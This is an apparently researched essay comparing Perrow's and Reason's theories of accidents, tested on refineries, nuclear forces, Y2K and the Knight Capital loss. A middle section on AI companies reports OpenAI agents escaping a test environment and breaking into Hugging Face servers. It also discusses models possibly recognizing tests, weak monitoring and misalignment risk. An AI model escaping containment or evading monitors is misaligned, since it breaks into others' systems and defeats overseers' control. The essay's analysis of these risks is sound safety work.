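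These comparisons do not refute Perrow, because they count every kind of accident and he expected mines to have mainly component failure accidents. The opposite result would not have confirmed his theory either, because industries differ in what can go wrong. As Leveson and colleagues point out, a factory that makes teddy bears, however complex its machinery, is less dangerous than one that makes toxic chemicals.

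Another problem, which Perrow admitted in a footnote, is that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If air traffic control causes few accidents, he wrote, an analyst may decide that it cannot be very complex or tightly coupled and then look for evidence of that. He thought a proper test would need stricter definitions and systems he had not already examined.

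### Wolf's study of refineries

Frederick Wolf came closest to such a test. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he wrote that there had been "very few tests" of the theory since 1984. He and his colleague Berniker had reported one in 1999, and his doctoral dissertation followed in 2000. Perrow welcomed the 1999 study in *Accidents, Normal*, saying that it measured complexity and coupling effectively and supported his theory.

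The dissertation covered 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. Sammarco, an engineer who studied mining safety for the American government, describes how Wolf measured their complexity. Wolf treated a refinery as processing units connected by pipes. At each connection, the staff monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. He worked out how many states each quantity could be in and multiplied these numbers together. The product, the largest number of states the whole refinery could be in, was his index of complexity.

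If each quantity can be low, normal or high, a connection with three quantities has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Two such connections have 729 possible combined states, and ten have about 206 trillion.

Wolf judged coupling by the type of process. He classed continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch processes, because their steps have a fixed order and little slack. Batch processes give staff more freedom over timing and order. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

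This is the best statistical support for Perrow, but other explanations are possible. Wolf's index rises steeply with the number of connections, so it partly measures size, and Perrow insisted that a large system need not be complex. A large refinery also has more pipes that can leak, even if no two faults interact. Age may matter too. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes Hopkins on a study of American refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest. If the same was true of Wolf's sample, old equipment could account for some of the difference.

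Another problem is that the accidents he counted may include component failure accidents, such as a fire that starts because one worn seal fails. The study shows that complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidents, but Perrow's theory also requires that unexpected interactions caused the extra ones.

Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tested Perrow's premise that complexity makes a system harder to understand. He had 32 people operate simpler and more complex forms of a simulated lighting system, then rate them. They found the complex form less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Only five of the 15 mathematical measures of complexity he tried correlated with their ratings. The experiment supports Perrow's explanation of why operators get confused, but it did not measure accidents.

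### Sagan's study of nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with research on high-reliability organizations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Sagan called this a "tough test" for Perrow's theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear war, the country's leaders gave its prevention a high priority, and military discipline ought to have made the forces more reliable. He expected the theory to do badly but concluded that the evidence strongly supported it. He added to the theory, chiefly by emphasizing the limits of people's reasoning and the conflicting interests of groups within an organization.

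Leveson and colleagues call Sagan's collection of near misses masterful but think it may show either how lucky the United States was or how well its safeguards worked. The false missile warnings described earlier are ambiguous in the same way, because bomber crews started their engines but nobody launched an attack.

The fact that no accidental detonation has occurred doesn't show which reading is right. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 every year, the chance of sixty years without one would have been about 55 per cent. It would help more to know what kept each near miss from becoming a detonation. A planned safeguard would be evidence of a robust system, whereas somebody happening to notice the problem in time would be evidence of luck. Either way, Sagan's cases count against the idea that discipline and a commitment to safety can prevent dangerous failures entirely.

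### High-reliability organizations

Todd La Porte's group at Berkeley believed that the high-reliability organizations it studied ran complex, tightly coupled systems safely, which would contradict Perrow. Karlene Roberts, a member of the group, proposed identifying such organizations by asking how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the answer was in the tens of thousands, it was a high-reliability organization.

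The group considered flight operations on aircraft carriers the most extreme case it studied. According to an extract from its work in Remembered Sky's *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, the crews were young and largely inexperienced. Half the officers left every year, and the ship had to rebuild its working arrangements about every eighteen months, yet the Navy performed very well. Air traffic control and the electricity companies, by contrast, relied on long training and stable teams.

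Researchers in this tradition attributed good safety records to how people worked. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists several features they emphasized, including independent channels of communication, authority for the people closest to a problem, continuous training, and learning from near misses. If these features can prevent system accidents, Perrow was wrong to think that no organization could combine central control with local discretion.

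Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another, limits how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings, divert aircraft or cancel flights in bad weather. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that high-reliability organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity.

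This reply avoids the circular reasoning that Perrow warned about, a particular risk here because air traffic control was his own example. Anyone can check the sectors and the distances between aircraft without knowing the accident record. The Berkeley findings therefore do not refute Perrow's theory, but they give it little support, because the safety of loosely coupled systems does not show that tightly coupled ones must have accidents.

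Dulac and colleagues also doubt that the carriers were especially safe. Almost any hazardous activity could go wrong at any second, so an organization could pass Roberts's test and still have an accident every day. They prefer to compare accident rates for a particular activity over the same period, and they say the rate for carrier landings is relatively high. They suspect that carriers do worse in combat, when crews cannot postpone flights, but they found no statistics on this. One of their two examples, the USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner, involved a cruiser rather than a carrier.

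### The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 computer problem tested Perrow's theory on a date known in advance. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow considered the problem the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Some cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights failed, but the failures stayed isolated.

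In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credited the result partly to the enormous effort people had put into repairs and testing, and partly to everyone watching for failures. He had also overestimated how tightly the world's computers were coupled, so he suggested that the theory suits single systems whose parts have fixed connections, such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft. The links between such systems may be much looser, and people may get around a failure in ways no engineer planned.

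The episode does not refute the theory, because nobody can know what would have happened without the repairs. But Perrow misjudged the coupling, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use his chart to decide which technologies to ban.

The same episode gives some support to Reason's theory. The two-digit years were a latent condition that programmers had created decades earlier, and people found and corrected many instances before they could do harm. But this was an unusually easy case for the theory, because people already knew what kind of fault to look for and when it would matter.

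### Do latent conditions predict accidents?

Larouzee and Le Coze report that Reason conceded that no "crucial experiment" could reject the Swiss cheese model, and that he compared it with Freud's models. No result would count against it because investigators can nearly always find a weakness in each safeguard after an accident. If a plant with many weaknesses has no accident, a supporter can say that the weaknesses have not lined up yet.

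Reason's earlier claim that more latent conditions make an accident more likely is easier to test, provided researchers can measure the conditions beforehand. From the late 1980s, he and psychologists at Leiden worked on this in Tripod, a project funded by the oil company Shell. They developed indicators called general failure types. If the claim is right, plants with bad scores should later have more accidents than similar plants with good scores.

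The closest thing to such a result comes from research on Perrow's theory. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. The p-value was .01, which means that if there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong in about 1 in 100 such studies. The p-value does not measure how strong the relationship was.

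Wolf presented the result as support for Perrow. He argued that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself, presumably because a plant with less money has less slack. But a resource shortage created by managers is also a typical latent condition, like the staff cuts at Bhopal. The finding fits both theories, so it can't help decide between them. It also doesn't show that inspectors could have identified the specific weaknesses that led to each release.

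The Texas City refinery shows how hard it is to choose a good measure of safety, because an inspector who relied on its injury rate would have thought it safe. Before an explosion there in 2005, a gauge in one tower could measure only the first ten feet of liquid, and staff routinely ignored the alarm that sounded above that level, so operators did not know the tower had filled to the top. In Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, Bill Hoyle, a retired manager at the federal agency that investigated, says the refinery had a very low injury rate even though its process safety was "in shambles".

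A trade union surveyed 51 refineries and described conditions like those at Texas City as pervasive, though the industry maintained that its safety record was improving. If the union was right, an inspector could not have used these conditions to predict which refinery would explode next. The conditions might still have raised the risk at every refinery that had them, but to show this, researchers would need to compare those refineries with ones without them.

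Perneger's 2005 survey tested whether health professionals understood the Swiss cheese picture, which he showed them without explanation. It did not test whether Reason was right about the causes of accidents. Most respondents knew that a slice was a safeguard and a hole was a failure. Those who misread the arrow thought it led to an error, when it leads to harm. Most saw that closing a hole would make the system safer, but few said the same of adding a slice. The model's popularity is therefore not evidence that people in a hospital mean the same thing by it.

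### How testable is each theory?

Perrow's central claim is testable if researchers rate the complexity and coupling of each design before they look at its accidents, and if they separate system accidents from component failure accidents using a definition that different people apply in the same way. Otherwise, a supporter can always reclassify a safe system as loosely coupled or blame an accident that doesn't fit the theory on a careless manager. Reason's picture of how accidents happen is not testable, but his claim about the number of latent conditions is, if auditors count them before an accident and apply the same standard to plants that never have one.

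Researchers could compare the two theories directly by measuring complexity and auditing latent conditions at the same plants. If complex plants still had more system accidents than simple ones with equally good audit results, that would favour Perrow. If the difference disappeared, that would favour Reason, unless complexity had itself produced the latent conditions, as Reason believed it could.

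The worst accidents are too rare for this kind of study. Suppose a complex plant has one catastrophic accident in 1,000 years and a simple plant has one in 2,000. Researchers who watched 100 plants of each kind for ten years would expect one accident in the first group and half an accident in the second, far too few to reveal the difference. So they have to study smaller accidents, as Wolf did, and assume that these have the same causes as catastrophes. Texas City's low injury rate is a reason to doubt that assumption.

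## How do power and profit enter the explanation of accidents?

Researchers who test either theory depend on figures that industries compile about themselves, and Perrow thought these figures could leave out some of the harm. *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of American petrochemical plants, where accidents were rising. Owners had given the riskiest maintenance work to contractors, whose workers were inexperienced, badly trained and badly paid. The industry's safety statistics did not include these workers' deaths.

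The example is part of Perrow's political argument about who decides to build dangerous systems, who profits from them and who gets hurt. He made this argument alongside his theory of complexity and coupling.

### Who chooses the risky systems?

Perrow held elites responsible, the people in business and government with the power to get dangerous systems built. After Three Mile Island, he concluded that elites were promoting more and more systems that could cause a catastrophe, and that trying harder would not be enough to prevent one. The people who decide to build these systems are seldom the ones in most danger. Perrow thought the risk to a system's operators might be bearable, the risk to users and bystanders less so, and the risk to future generations least of all.

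Advising operators to try harder protects the decision to build the plant. The owner can keep the plant if retraining the operators is enough, but may lose it by admitting that nobody can run it safely.

Perrow also suspected that elites keep building such systems partly because catastrophes are hard to produce. In 1974 an explosion devastated a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and part of the nearby town. It was a Saturday, so few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping. Such luck can make a dangerous system look acceptable for decades.

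But an owner's interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false. The owner of a safe plant would also rather pay for training than close the plant. The political argument can explain why advice to try harder is popular, but whether the advice is good enough depends on how the system works.

### Why preventable accidents continue

Perrow used politics mainly to explain component failure accidents, which he thought people could prevent. He gave three reasons why they still happen in systems where the consequences could be terrible.

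Production pressure is one way that power and profit contribute to accidents. Global competition, privatization and deregulation push owners to run plants "hotter, faster, bigger", with more toxic and explosive ingredients, while regulators fail to keep up.

The people who investigate accidents often have a stake in the result. Babcock & Wilcox, which sold reactors, blamed the operators at Three Mile Island even though it had received Michelson's memo. The President's Commission, which did not sell reactors, looked for causes beyond the operators' error. This contrast supports Perrow, but it also shows that a society can assign the investigation to people with less of a stake in the result.

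Perrow called the remaining reason the socialization of risk, by which he meant making the public bear the consequences of accidents. His example is a large reinsurance company, which insures other insurers. It collected premiums in many currencies and found that it could earn more by moving the money between them than by insuring property carefully. It hired more traders and cut its staff of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors no longer had time to assess each property properly, and managers encouraged them to accept risky ones because every new policy brought in more money to trade. The public lived with more fires, and the company's losses from fires and explosions rose, but its trading profits more than covered those losses.

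Perrow does not name the company or give any figures, so the example cannot show how common the practice was. The practice also did not require anyone to want more fires. Perrow described the case as an unexpected interaction between financial markets and plant safety, so it resembles one of his system accidents as much as a decision by an elite.

### What Reason's account of managers leaves out

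In Reason's account, managers also neglect safety, but mostly because they misjudge it when they divide resources between production and safety. They make mistakes much as the pilots and nurses below them do, so his remedy was to give them better information.

Better information will not help if somebody else bears the cost of an accident. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 2 million dollars a year and reduces the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. An accident would cost the company 50 million dollars and its neighbours 950 million. The safeguard saves the company an average of 450,000 dollars a year, much less than it costs, but it saves the company and its neighbours together 9 million. A manager who knew these figures but looked only at the company's accounts would turn it down. Reason's theory hardly applies to this manager, who has not made an error. It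 also starts from an organization that already runs a dangerous process, so it hardly addresses whether anybody should run it.

Reason's account still fits some cases better than Perrow's. The accident at Three Mile Island hurt the plant's owner far more than the neighbours, which suggests the company ignored the warnings through misjudgement. At Bhopal, the harm fell much more heavily on outsiders.

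### Interests without profit

Scott Sagan's study of the American nuclear forces shows that group interests can undermine safety even without a profit motive. According to Perrow's summary, the interests of groups within and among the many organizations involved made training ineffective and often prevented people from learning from accidents. The lessons they did draw sometimes made matters worse. These interests, production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety.

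Lee Clarke, another sociologist, found something similar after dioxins contaminated an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York. The accident was a simple component failure, but the organizations with a stake in it fought over its cause, how to define the risk, who was responsible and who would control the cleanup.

Clarke later studied what he called fantasy documents. An organization that wants to do something dangerous may have to show that it could cope with a disaster nobody has experienced, so it writes a plan based on unrealistic assumptions and much smaller incidents. His examples include plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown, protecting Americans in an all-out nuclear war, and containing massive oil spills. Scientists lend such plans credibility, and regulators, politicians and the public accept them.

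Clarke calls a plan a fantasy when its assumptions are unrealistic and it mainly serves to win permission. Extrapolation alone does not make it one, because any plan for an unprecedented disaster has to extrapolate from something. To check whether Clarke's criticism applies to a plan, someone with no stake in whether permission is granted has to examine the assumptions.

### Does power replace the original theory?

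Hopkins objected that writers who bring interest groups and power into normal accident theory are replacing it, not expanding it. The original theory explains accidents by the structure of the system, so they could happen even if everyone had good intentions. The political argument explains accidents by what people want, and it applies just as well to simple systems. A company can shift the cost of a burst dam onto the people downstream even if the dam has no interactive complexity.

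Perrow's later work gives Hopkins some support. Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* describes how Perrow explained the failures of American regulators, including the NRC. He pointed to "capture" by the nuclear industry, in which the regulator came to serve the companies it was supposed to control. He also mentioned commissioners who owed their posts to politicians, and a shortage of inspectors. Complexity and coupling are only incidental to this analysis, and closer links between an agency's scientists, inspectors and commissioners might even improve its work.

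Perrow could reply that structure explains the rare system accidents and power explains the much more common preventable ones. That would make his position consistent, but he would be conceding Hopkins's main point, because normal accident theory would then not explain most accidents.

Jean-Christophe Le Coze revisited Perrow's *Normal Accidents* thirty years after it appeared, in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He notes that disasters have continued, as Perrow expected. But critics have found the book too deterministic about technology and too narrow to explain the social side of accidents. Le Coze argues that the book has a second, underlying message, which is arguably its most valuable contribution. Perrow's political argument is a natural candidate for this message, since it can explain why disasters continue even in systems that are neither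 complex nor tightly coupled.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to AI. They argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Bhopal and Fukushima, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They therefore reject the idea that these were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They also warn that an organization can end up following risk management procedures for their own sake, without reducing the risk.

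### Anthropic and its outside evaluator

AI companies are a useful test of the political argument because they write many of the assessments of how dangerous their own systems are. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden. It also argues that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards should limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Part of the argument relies on experience with earlier models, which is the sort of extrapolation Clarke distrusted. But the report lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more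 often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

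The terms of the review would have worried Perrow. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to remove passages from their review or veto it, so it could have suppressed an unwelcome finding. It removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it had begun to give a METR team much the same access as an employee, and METR would publish the results. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

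Payment is a harder problem. METR took no money from Anthropic for its work inside the company that autumn, though it accepted free use of the models. But Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

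Some of Anthropic's disclosures are hard to explain by self-interest, because a company that wanted only to reassure people would have had little reason to publish them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report raised the rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company also admitted that, over eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

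METR's later work provides evidence on the other side. In November, METR published another assessment after looking much more closely at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

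Readers could see METR's conclusion but not most of the best evidence for it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for every deletion, since details of its research would help competitors. Perrow's point is that outsiders cannot check those reasons, and that the company deciding what to withhold has money at stake.

### OpenAI and its safety researchers

The dispute at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, concerns people who pass information to outsiders. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 9 October, gives both sides' accounts. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later dismissed the researchers Tomek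 Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of the violations.

The researchers gave a different explanation. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

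Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee may mishandle them while doing valuable safety work. OpenAI had also invited METR in, and METR's report was public before the dismissals, so they could not have suppressed it, though they could still make employees more guarded with the next investigator. The political argument does not depend on OpenAI's motive, because even an independent investigator needs explanations from employees who depend on the company for their jobs.

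### Drift without villains

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a rival explanation, the normalization of deviance, from her study of the Challenger disaster. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they come to regard the practice as normal. This can happen without greed or concealment. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. By January 1986, engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, whereas previously NASA would have had to show that it was safe. The managers who approved Challenger's launch believed it was safe.

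Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Success without a disaster seems to show that the current precautions are enough.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching the people who make decisions.
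- Outside oversight gradually loses its independence.

All four can operate while everyone follows the rules, so a company could complete every safety test it has promised and still become less safe. For example, when a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, the company may take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good.

Their example of weakened oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the FAA, and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues attribute this to trust built up over decades. Kroll and colleagues put more weight on business pressure, which they say led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. Both accounts are plausible, because Boeing had a strong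 commercial reason to modify an old aircraft, and years of success had made the arrangement with the FAA seem safe.

Barkett and colleagues admit they cannot prove AI companies are drifting. Researchers leave and companies revise their safety policies, but these could equally be signs of learning. They suggest comparing many revisions over time to see whether changes follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or moves by competitors, which would point to drift. For instance, Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and researchers could check what preceded each one.

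This comparison would not distinguish drift from Perrow's explanation, since he also expected competition to weaken safety. What people knew at the time is better evidence. In a company that has drifted, insiders believe the reassuring account they give the public. If they are more worried in private than in public, drift alone cannot explain the difference.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives one small example by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was therefore firmer than the company's private judgement, but not the opposite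 of it, because Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

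## How does each theory explain the Knight Capital trading loss of 2012?

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes because a program that nobody meant to run kept buying and selling shares. The case resembles a possible AI failure more closely than a reactor accident does, since software took the harmful actions itself, faster than anyone could check them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the fullest public account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

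### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. The router contained an old function called Power Peg. When Knight still used it, a counter tracked how many shares Power Peg had traded and stopped it once the customer's order was complete.

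Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter earlier in the router's code so that another application could use it. After that change, Power Peg could no longer stop automatically, but nobody retested it.

In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code to take part in it and to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, staff installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The flag then activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

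The programme opened on 1 August. From about 8.01 that morning, orders for trading before the market opened triggered 97 emails from one of Knight's internal systems to a group of staff, naming the router and describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending out orders for shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

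The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars' worth of shares it did not want, and it had sold about 3.15 billion dollars' worth that it did not have. It lost the 460 million dollars on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors also paid or received the wrong price.

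The staff's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. While the router was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and further incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the router spread orders evenly, up to eight times as many new orders could now go wrong. The SEC's order does not give the time of this change or its share of the loss, so readers cannot tell from it how much Knight would have lost without the change.

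Knight's share price fell by 75 per cent the next day, according to an account published by IT Revolution, and within a week the firm had to sell 70 per cent of itself to stay solvent. It merged with a competitor in 2013. The SEC fined it 12 million dollars and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a 2010 rule on how brokers must control their access to the markets.

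### The loss as a product of latent conditions

Nearly everything the SEC found fits into Reason's theory. He would have counted the missing safeguards as latent conditions too, since Knight had lacked them for at least a year, but listing them separately makes it easier to distinguish the possible causes of the trouble from the safeguards that could have stopped it.

| Finding | Classification |
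|---|---|
| Power Peg stayed on the servers after 2003 | Latent condition |
| Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg | Latent condition |
| The new code reused Power Peg's flag | Latent condition |
| A technician missed the eighth server | Latent condition, created by a slip |
| Error emails went to staff who did not treat them as alerts | Latent condition |
| The main monitoring tool showed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged in heavy trading | Latent condition |
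| Reviews of the firm's controls ignored possible router malfunctions | Latent condition |
| Staff removed the new code from seven servers | Active failure |
| Staff left the router connected while they looked for the cause | Active failure |
| Nobody had to check the technician's work | Missing safeguard |
| Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Missing safeguard |
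| No automatic limit stopped trading when the firm's exposure grew too large | Missing safeguard |
| Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Missing safeguard |

The technician's slip, where an investigator looking for operator error would probably stop, is the hardest item to classify. An active failure has an immediate effect, but the slip had no effect until orders with the flag arrived on 1 August. It more closely resembles the maintenance errors in Reason's nuclear data, where the most common human problem was also a missed step.

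Managers had several chances to find the weaknesses. In 2011 Knight's compliance department led an assessment of whether the firm met the SEC's new rule and concluded that it did. The staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later adopted written procedures for regular reviews, but employees disagreed about whether some of these required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

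An earlier loss illustrates Reason's distinction between types (general failings) and tokens (their particular instances). In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated false price quotes from it on Monday morning. This cost the firm nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders to the market, whatever the cause. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only "the exact problem at hand", the same mistake McDonnell Douglas made with the DC-10's cargo door.

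Production pressure may also have been a latent condition. IT Revolution's account says that Knight's chief executive hesitated for a year about joining the exchange's programme, then committed the firm once the SEC approved it, which left the developers about thirty days. The dates are consistent with this, since the SEC approved the programme on 3 July, four weeks before it began. The SEC's order does not examine whether the short timetable contributed to the missed server. The regulator had little reason to raise the question, because the timing of its own approval had helped make the timetable short.

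### The loss as a normal accident

Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman apply Perrow's theory to the case in *Preventing Crashes*. They argue that the American stock market has become a complex, tightly coupled system, so the greatest threats to its stability are now "unpredictable and unpreventable accidents".

The start of the malfunction fits Perrow's idea of a system accident well, because several small failures combined in a way nobody anticipated. The disconnected counter had done no harm for seven years. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if the technician had updated all eight servers. Missing a server would probably have caused little trouble if the new code had used a new flag, which Power Peg would not have recognized. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have stopped after completing each order.

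Knight's system also had several features on Perrow's list of complex systems. The counter served more than one part of the system, so a change that suited one application disabled another. The flag linked old and new code in a way that the staff had apparently forgotten or never known about. The staff's information was also indirect. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from.

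This confusion helps explain the failed repair. When trouble follows an update, engineers commonly restore the last version that worked. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a critique of the SEC's order by the engineer John Allspaw, treats the staff's decision to do this as unsurprising. The staff had good reason to suspect the new code, but the trouble arose because one server lacked it. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they cut the injection.

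The speed of trading left the staff little time to work this out. The router made about 1,500 trades a second on average, and the firm lost about 10 million dollars a minute. Chicago Fed (2012), a newsletter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, points out that people had plenty of opportunity to catch errors when trading was slower. It recommends automated controls at every step of a high-speed trade, with people overseeing them.

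But the coupling was looser than in a reactor, because Knight could have stopped the faulty orders by disconnecting its router. Clearfield and colleagues suggest that firms are reluctant to disconnect because they fear punishment under a rule that requires some of them to quote prices continuously. That would mean regulation had tightened the coupling, but they give no evidence that this fear influenced anyone at Knight.

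Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, also apply Perrow's theory to automated markets, drawing on 189 interviews with people in the industry. Their main example of a normal accident is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many firms' programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. They think a firm might avoid a collapse like Knight's by adopting the practices of high-reliability organizations. This is more plausible than calling the collapse unpreventable. Clearfield and colleagues themselves recommend that firms report faulty software installations, even harmless ones, so that the industry can prevent catastrophic failures.

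### Which single change would have stopped it?

If Reason's theory explains the loss, a competent reviewer could have named at least one change beforehand that would have prevented it. If the loss was a normal accident in Perrow's sense, any change that would have prevented it should look important only in hindsight.

| Change | Effect on the loss | Could a reviewer have named it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
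| Delete Power Peg after 2003 | Would have prevented it | Yes, as routine tidying, but with no sign that it was urgent |
| Retest Power Peg in 2005 | Would have prevented it if Knight had then repaired or deleted the function | Only if the reviewer knew that orders could still activate it |
| Use a new flag | Would probably have prevented it | Perhaps, by asking what would happen if an update reached only some servers |
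| Have a second technician check the servers | Would probably have prevented it | Yes |
| Treat the emails as alerts | Might have prevented it, since staff had 89 minutes before the market opened | Unlikely, without knowing that these emails would matter |
| Compare orders entering and leaving the router | Would have kept it small if a mismatch stopped trading | Yes |
| Stop trading automatically at a set exposure | Would have kept it small | Yes |
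| Leave the new code on the seven servers | Would have reduced it by an unknown amount | No, because the staff did not yet understand the fault |

A reviewer would have struggled to name the changes that depended on foreseeing how the flag, the counter and the missed server would interact. An automatic limit on the firm's exposure did not require that foresight, because it would have worked whatever had caused the faulty orders.

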